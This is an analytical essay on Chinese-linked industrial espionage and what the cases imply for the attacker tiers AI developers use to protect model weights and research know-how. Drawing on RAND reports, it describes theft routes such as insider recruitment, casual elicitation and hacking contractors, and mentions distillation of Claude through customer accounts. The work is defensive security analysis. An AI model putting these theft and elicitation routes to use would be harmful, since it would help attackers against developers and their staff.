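The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 152 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States in its *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022). Where CSIS could identify the actor and the motive, 45% of the actors worked for the Chinese military or government and 30% were private Chinese citizens.

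The updated CSIS survey lists 224 instances, including covert influence operations, which are not theft. The Lithuanian research centre EESC calculated that 31% took place between 2000 and 2012 and the rest later, up to 2023, or roughly five a year in the first period and 14 a year in the second. Some of the increase may be real, but security companies and prosecutors also publicised far more cases after 2012.

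The CSIS survey is not a reliable measure of how often companies steal without state help. Its researchers looked for intelligence officers and their agents, and left out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits against Chinese entities, the category that includes Cisco's suit. They also excluded smuggling and espionage against American companies in China. Using different criteria, The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) analysed 274 documented cases worldwide, more than CSIS later found in the United States alone. Neither total is an estimate of all Chinese espionage.

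How cases were selected affects claims about how common such theft is much more than claims about a particular theft. Sinovel's contract with AMSC's engineer is good evidence of that theft however prosecutors came to investigate, but it can't show what proportion of Chinese turbine makers would have offered a similar contract.

### French and American precedents

France did much the same thing to American companies. Pierre Marion, who ran the French foreign intelligence service in 1981 and 1982, said on American television in 1991 that he had set up a branch to collect foreign companies' secrets. He regarded the United States as a military ally but an economic competitor. According to press reports in 1990, French agents were inside the European offices of IBM, Texas Instruments and Corning, and some of the information went to Bull, France's state-owned computer maker. Hughes Aircraft stayed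 away from the 1993 Paris Air Show after a French list of American companies to target leaked.

If the reports about Bull were right, French intelligence stole for a state-owned company, which is the highest of the five degrees. Marion's admission is stronger evidence of a state programme than exists in most of the Chinese cases, because he ran it. But he left office in 1982 and could not vouch for what his successors did, and no American court tested the later reports.

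The United States has spied on foreign companies too, but says it does not pass their secrets to American competitors. In 2001 a European Parliament committee concluded that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand intercepted international communications through a network called Echelon. It also concluded that American agencies intercepted companies' messages, particularly when large contracts were at stake. It warned that the information could give American firms an advantage, but found no proven case of an agency passing it to them.

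American officials justified the interception as a way to catch bribery. James Woolsey, who ran the CIA from 1993 to 1995, wrote in 2000 that when the United States caught European companies paying bribes, it complained to the government taking them and told the American bidders nothing. An American company could still win the contract as a result, and so benefit from its government's spying without receiving any technology, much as the Chinese state can benefit from a theft it knows nothing about.

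In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster TV Globo reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, listed the state-controlled oil company Petrobras as an NSA target. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, replied that American agencies collected economic information but did not steal trade secrets for American companies or give them intelligence to make them more competitive. The published documents did not show what the NSA had obtained from Petrobras or whether anyone outside the government received it, so they neither confirm nor refute Clapper's denial.

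One practical reason to find the denial plausible is that the United States has few state-owned manufacturers, so an agency that passed on a foreign company's designs would have to favour one private firm over its American competitors. France, by contrast, had state-owned Bull, and China has large state-owned companies in most of the industries it wants to develop. The American rule is least reassuring in defence, because private contractors build most American weapons and the directive Barack Obama issued in January 2014 prohibited collecting trade secrets for commercial advantage but allowed it for national security.

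## What the cases mean for the attacker tiers used by AI developers

AI developers plan their security around classes of attacker, usually the five tiers in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, which ranks attackers by money, people and time. State-linked firms fit this scale badly, because a dispute with one may expose a company to attackers with very different resources. In 2011 Sinovel, a customer of AMSC, got AMSC's source code by hiring an engineer, which took no hacking skill. In 2012, according to CrowdStrike, Chinese military hackers broke into AMSC's network during its legal fight with Sinovel.

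### Five tiers and five security levels

RAND (2024) calls the tiers operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and pairs each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a second RAND report, reuses the definitions in its discussion of protecting research know-how.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Other resources | Matching level |
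| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or the insider's own access | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
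| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2 a developer keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 it reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights and runs an insider-threat programme. At SL4 it isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. RAND is less confident about the highest level, which "could plausibly be claimed to" stop most top-priority state operations.

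OC3 combines insiders and outside gangs, which are very different attackers. A disgruntled researcher may have little money or hacking skill, but starts with access that a gang would need months to get. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, and its SL3 includes the measures needed for both.

### Why the tiers don't separate companies from states

RAND's examples encourage readers to see the lower tiers as companies and criminals and the upper ones as governments, since RAND lists industrial espionage organisations under OC3 and many state-sponsored groups under OC4. Developers have used the same division. An earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling increasingly capable models, included a security standard meant to protect against theft by non-state attackers.

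RAND grades operations rather than the organisations that run them. Its OC2 examples include capable hacker groups running low-priority attacks, and it says that a tier's written definition overrides its title. By that definition, a crude fake email is a low-tier operation even when an intelligence service sends it, and a company runs a high-tier operation if military hackers help it for a week.

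The tiers' methods overlap too. RAND's experts considered 38 ways of stealing weights and judged only eight to be infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. These estimates are for a victim with basic SL1 defences, so the gap between the tiers is probably wider at a well-defended company. They are also for a single attempt, so an attacker who can make many attempts has a better chance of success than estimated.

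A government mostly adds legal protection, reach and secret knowledge of software flaws. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview, the lead researcher on the 2024 report said that Chinese rules require researchers and organisations to report newly found flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. This is a little broad, because the rules require makers of network products to report flaws but only encourage independent researchers to do so. Even so, a steady supply of unpatched flaws would help a state's hackers get through several layers of defence that might stop a gang that knows of only one or two.

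An attacker's tier also depends on where the target operates. RAND mostly assumes a foreign government working secretly from a distance, and warns that companies based where that government's security services operate freely are much harder to protect. The French engine manufacturer had an office in Suzhou, where a Chinese intelligence officer could meet its employees over dinner. An AI developer with staff or a data centre in the attacker's home country would be similarly exposed.

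### Hacking companies that work for the state

Private contractors make it even harder to tell companies from the state. In China, some hackers work for ordinary registered companies whose customers include the security services.

In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three men connected with Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation technology company Trimble. Security researchers had already linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security. The prosecutors didn't mention the Chinese government, so someone who read only the indictment would have classed the hackers as criminals rather than state-linked attackers.

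In 2020 prosecutors charged three staff of Chengdu 404, a firm in Sichuan, over a hacking campaign that affected more than 100 companies and organisations around the world. They alleged that one of the men had boasted of his connections to the Ministry of State Security. They also described attacks for profit, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays. The same people may therefore have worked for the state in some operations and for their own profit in others.

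The best evidence about this trade comes from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor whose internal files, including contracts, sales material and staff messages, appeared online in February 2024. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked on the orders of government agencies and sometimes hacked first and then looked for a buyer. They said the company charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

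Those prices fall within the budgets of OC2 and OC3, though the hackers also had some of the legal cover that RAND reserves for higher tiers. Such a contractor is itself a state-linked firm, but the alleged buyers were government agencies, and the charges do not show that a manufacturer like Sinovel could have placed an order. The closest evidence of that is the 2014 allegation that a state-owned steel company hired Unit 61398 for programming work, which may not have involved theft.

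### Five cases graded twice

The same theft can fall into very different tiers depending on whether it is graded by method or by backing. RAND did not grade any of these cases. The tiers below are rough judgments based on public evidence, and another reader could reasonably place several cases in different tiers.

| Case | Method used | Tier by method | Backing available | Tier by backing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
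| Huawei and T-Mobile | Visiting engineers took photographs and a robot arm | OC3 for access, OC1 for skill | A rich company; no state help shown | OC3 |
| Sinovel and AMSC | Hired the victim's engineer | OC3 | Minority state shareholding; alleged military hacking the next year | OC3, or OC4 if the allegation is true |
| Jinhua, UMC and Micron | Partner hired engineers who brought files | OC3 | Billions in state funding; no state spies shown | OC3 to OC4 |
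| C919 suppliers | Fake emails, trap websites and recruited employees | OC3 to OC4 | Ministry of State Security | OC4, possibly OC5 |
| Linwei Ding and Google | Copied files to a personal account | OC3 for access, OC1 for skill | His own start-up | OC1 to OC2 |

The methods cluster around OC3, largely because RAND puts every insider there, but the backers range from a lone engineer's start-up to a national intelligence service. The method used in a theft is therefore weak evidence of who is behind it.

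An attacker's budget is also a poor guide to its tier. Sinovel offered AMSC's engineer more than RAND's budget limit for OC3, but he downloaded the code nine days after receiving the contract, so Sinovel had probably paid him little by then. Jinhua promised UMC far more, but the money was for a real development project. Huawei could have afforded an OC4 budget, but its engineers used badges to get in and a laptop bag to carry out what they took.

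The five cases probably make the typical method look simpler than it is, because skilled thefts are less likely to come to light. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Know-how that a person can carry out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer another reason why simple methods recur. They studied algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, such as a better way of filtering training data. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, but an engineer can explain some of these techniques in a short conversation.

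The researchers listed 44 ways of stealing such knowledge, including elicitation through casual talk, former employees, job applicants planted by a rival, and reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. Experts rated approaches through people, and other non-cyber routes that exploit weak procedures, as highly feasible at every tier from OC1 to OC5. They also thought even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, misconfigured systems and compromised outside software. These routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

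The researchers converted yes-or-no judgements from 20 participants into the five-point ratings. "Highly feasible" therefore means that experts agreed an attack was possible, but the researchers did not measure how often it succeeds. The cases support the experts' judgement, since engineers in the Sinovel, UMC and Google cases took knowledge from their employers without advanced hacking.

Anyone with enough computing power can run stolen model weights immediately, but using stolen know-how, such as a training method, requires the chips, data and engineers to build a new model. A criminal gang has none of these and would have to sell the know-how, while a competing AI company already has them. Know-how is therefore most valuable to rival companies, although a government might steal it for them. It can also lose its value within weeks if other researchers discover the same technique.

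Nevo used a simple calculation in the interview to show why developers should limit access to weights. Suppose 50 employees can copy them, and the company is 98% sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is:

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.364$$

If each of 50 employees independently has a 98% chance of keeping a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 64%. With ten employees, it falls to about 18%. The 98% is an assumption, and real employees probably leak far less often, or companies would lose their secrets constantly. But a state service can lower that figure for the people it chooses without using any advanced technology, by finding an employee with debts or threatening someone's relatives.

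### Three ways to plan

One approach is to plan for the strongest possible backer, which means assuming that a state-linked rival will have the state's help. The main argument for this is that mistakes are irreversible, because nobody can recall a copied file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say the isolated buildings and vetted staff needed at the highest security level can take years to arrange, so a developer that waits for proof of state involvement will start too late. Experts may also underestimate what states can do, since they mostly see the attacks that failed or came to light.

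Applied consistently, the approach makes the tiers nearly useless. Almost any sizeable Chinese company could in principle get help from its government, so nearly all of them would belong in OC4 or OC5. The approach is also expensive, since the highest protection for know-how includes on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. Researchers working under those rules would share fewer ideas and some would leave, which could reduce a developer's lead more than a theft would.

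The cases favour planning for the method an attacker is most likely to use. This would have protected T-Mobile, AMSC and Google, where the weak points were, respectively, badges, one engineer's access and an alarm that came 19 months late. Basic controls are cheap, and they work without identifying the thief's backer, which courts have often failed to do after years of investigation.

Closing the easy routes into a company works less well against an attacker who can change methods. An ordinary rival may give up, but one backed by a state service can try something harder. The hackers who attacked the C919's suppliers recruited insiders when they could not get into a company remotely.

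The help a state can give a firm is limited by its number of skilled people, so a developer can ask whether its asset would be worth their time. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and describes OC5 operations as rare. A phone-testing robot would be unlikely to be chosen as a target. The weights of a leading AI model probably would, because AI is a stated priority of the Chinese government and because stealing the weights avoids the cost of training, which Nevo put at nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

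This test is weak because only the top tier is really scarce. RAND notes that a state can reuse its existing hacking tools at little extra cost, and contractors like i-Soon make further attacks cheaper. If CrowdStrike was right about AMSC, the Chinese military spent time on a commercial lawsuit, which suggests that the threshold for state help can be low. Outsiders also cannot see a government's priorities, which may change after a trade dispute or a new industrial plan.

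The approaches disagree least about the weights of the most capable models. On any plausible view of state priorities, those weights are worth an OC4 operation, and a developer should protect them against one. For most other assets, the attacker's likely method is a better guide to the protection needed than the strongest backer it could have. RAND's framework allows this, since a company can choose SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its techniques. The hardest assets to assign a level to are the few techniques that would give a rival a lasting advantage, because they are as valuable as weights but must be shared with the researchers who use them.

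### What developers say about states and rivals

Developers' published policies focus more on what a model can do than on who might steal it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the version adopted in 2026, explains that the company had built the policy on "if-then" commitments, which required stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability.

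The version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 was unusually specific about attackers. It required ASL-3 protections, the company's third level, to stop corporate espionage teams, criminal groups, and state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic had therefore recognised the problem of state backing, but it excluded the strongest state-linked attackers because it judged that the models concerned would add little to the harm they could do. That reasoning fits weapons and sabotage better than commercial theft, because a rival gains from any good model.

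Anthropic's plans to prevent misuse also cover state attackers. A goal archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to build a better method of testing its safeguards, partly to eventually keep ahead of large state-backed teams trying to get around them. The goal concerned attempts to trick a model into helping with weapons, not theft of the model's weights. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026.

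The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead express their recommended protections as RAND security levels. This avoids labelling an attacker as a company or a state, but the reader still has to know which attackers each level is meant to stop.

Corporate rivals appear most clearly in developers' complaints about distillation. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported Anthropic's October 2026 claim that new defences had left copiers with 90% to 99% less reasoning text. Anthropic named the Chinese developer Z.ai among those copying Claude. Copiers distil a model through customer accounts rather than by hacking, so protecting the weights does not stop them.

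Anthropic has since tightened its physical and digital security. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He estimated that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind American ones, so a successful theft of weights could erase most of that gap.

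The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the claim. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged gaps in its security against state hackers and sophisticated insiders in its August risk report.

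Press accounts presented this mainly as a weakness against Chinese state hackers, but SL3 is meant to stop insiders and industrial spies. If the report is right, a company just below SL3 may also be vulnerable to the kind of theft that Sinovel and UMC's engineers committed, with no help from a state service.

### The cost of suspecting people by nationality

If the strongest backer is China, a developer may be tempted to watch its Chinese employees more closely than others. The concern is real, because China's National Intelligence Law covers citizens as well as companies, and the security services can put pressure on relatives in China. An employee with close family there may therefore be easier to threaten.

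Nationality is still a crude proxy for that kind of exposure, because many Chinese-born researchers have no close family in China, and people of any nationality can have debts or a grievance. Some of the people involved in these thefts did not fit the stereotype. The engineer Sinovel recruited was a Serb working in Austria, and Robert Maegerle, who helped Walter Liew copy DuPont's process, had worked for DuPont for 35 years.

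Singling out Chinese-born employees is also a poor way to find thieves. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, 400 of them born in China, and that one person in the Chinese-born group and one among the other 1,600 would sell its secrets. The rate is four times as high among the Chinese-born staff, yet singling them out puts 399 innocent people under suspicion and misses one of the two thieves. A real company would not know the rates, and managers who expected to find Chinese spies would probably overestimate the difference.

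Suspicion can also make security worse. Employees who expect their background to count against them have less reason to report a strange approach from a supposed university official, or to admit that they told a friend too much. The GE engineer David Zheng had broken company rules before the FBI interviewed him, and the case against Xu Yanjun depended on Zheng's cooperation. American law generally forbids employers to treat workers differently because of their national origin, with some exceptions for security clearances. The failed China Initiative prosecutions show how much weak suspicions can harm researchers, even those who are eventually cleared.

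Strict personnel rules can have a similar effect without mentioning nationality. For know-how that needs protection from OC4 attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list strict international travel policies, reports on personal relationships and surveillance for insider risk. Those rules would burden a researcher with parents in Shanghai far more than one with parents in Ohio. A developer can reduce this burden by relying first on controls that apply to a role, such as limiting each person to part of a project and requiring two people to approve access to weights. Those controls would have limited what Ding could copy from Google, and they would work equally well against a thief nobody suspected.
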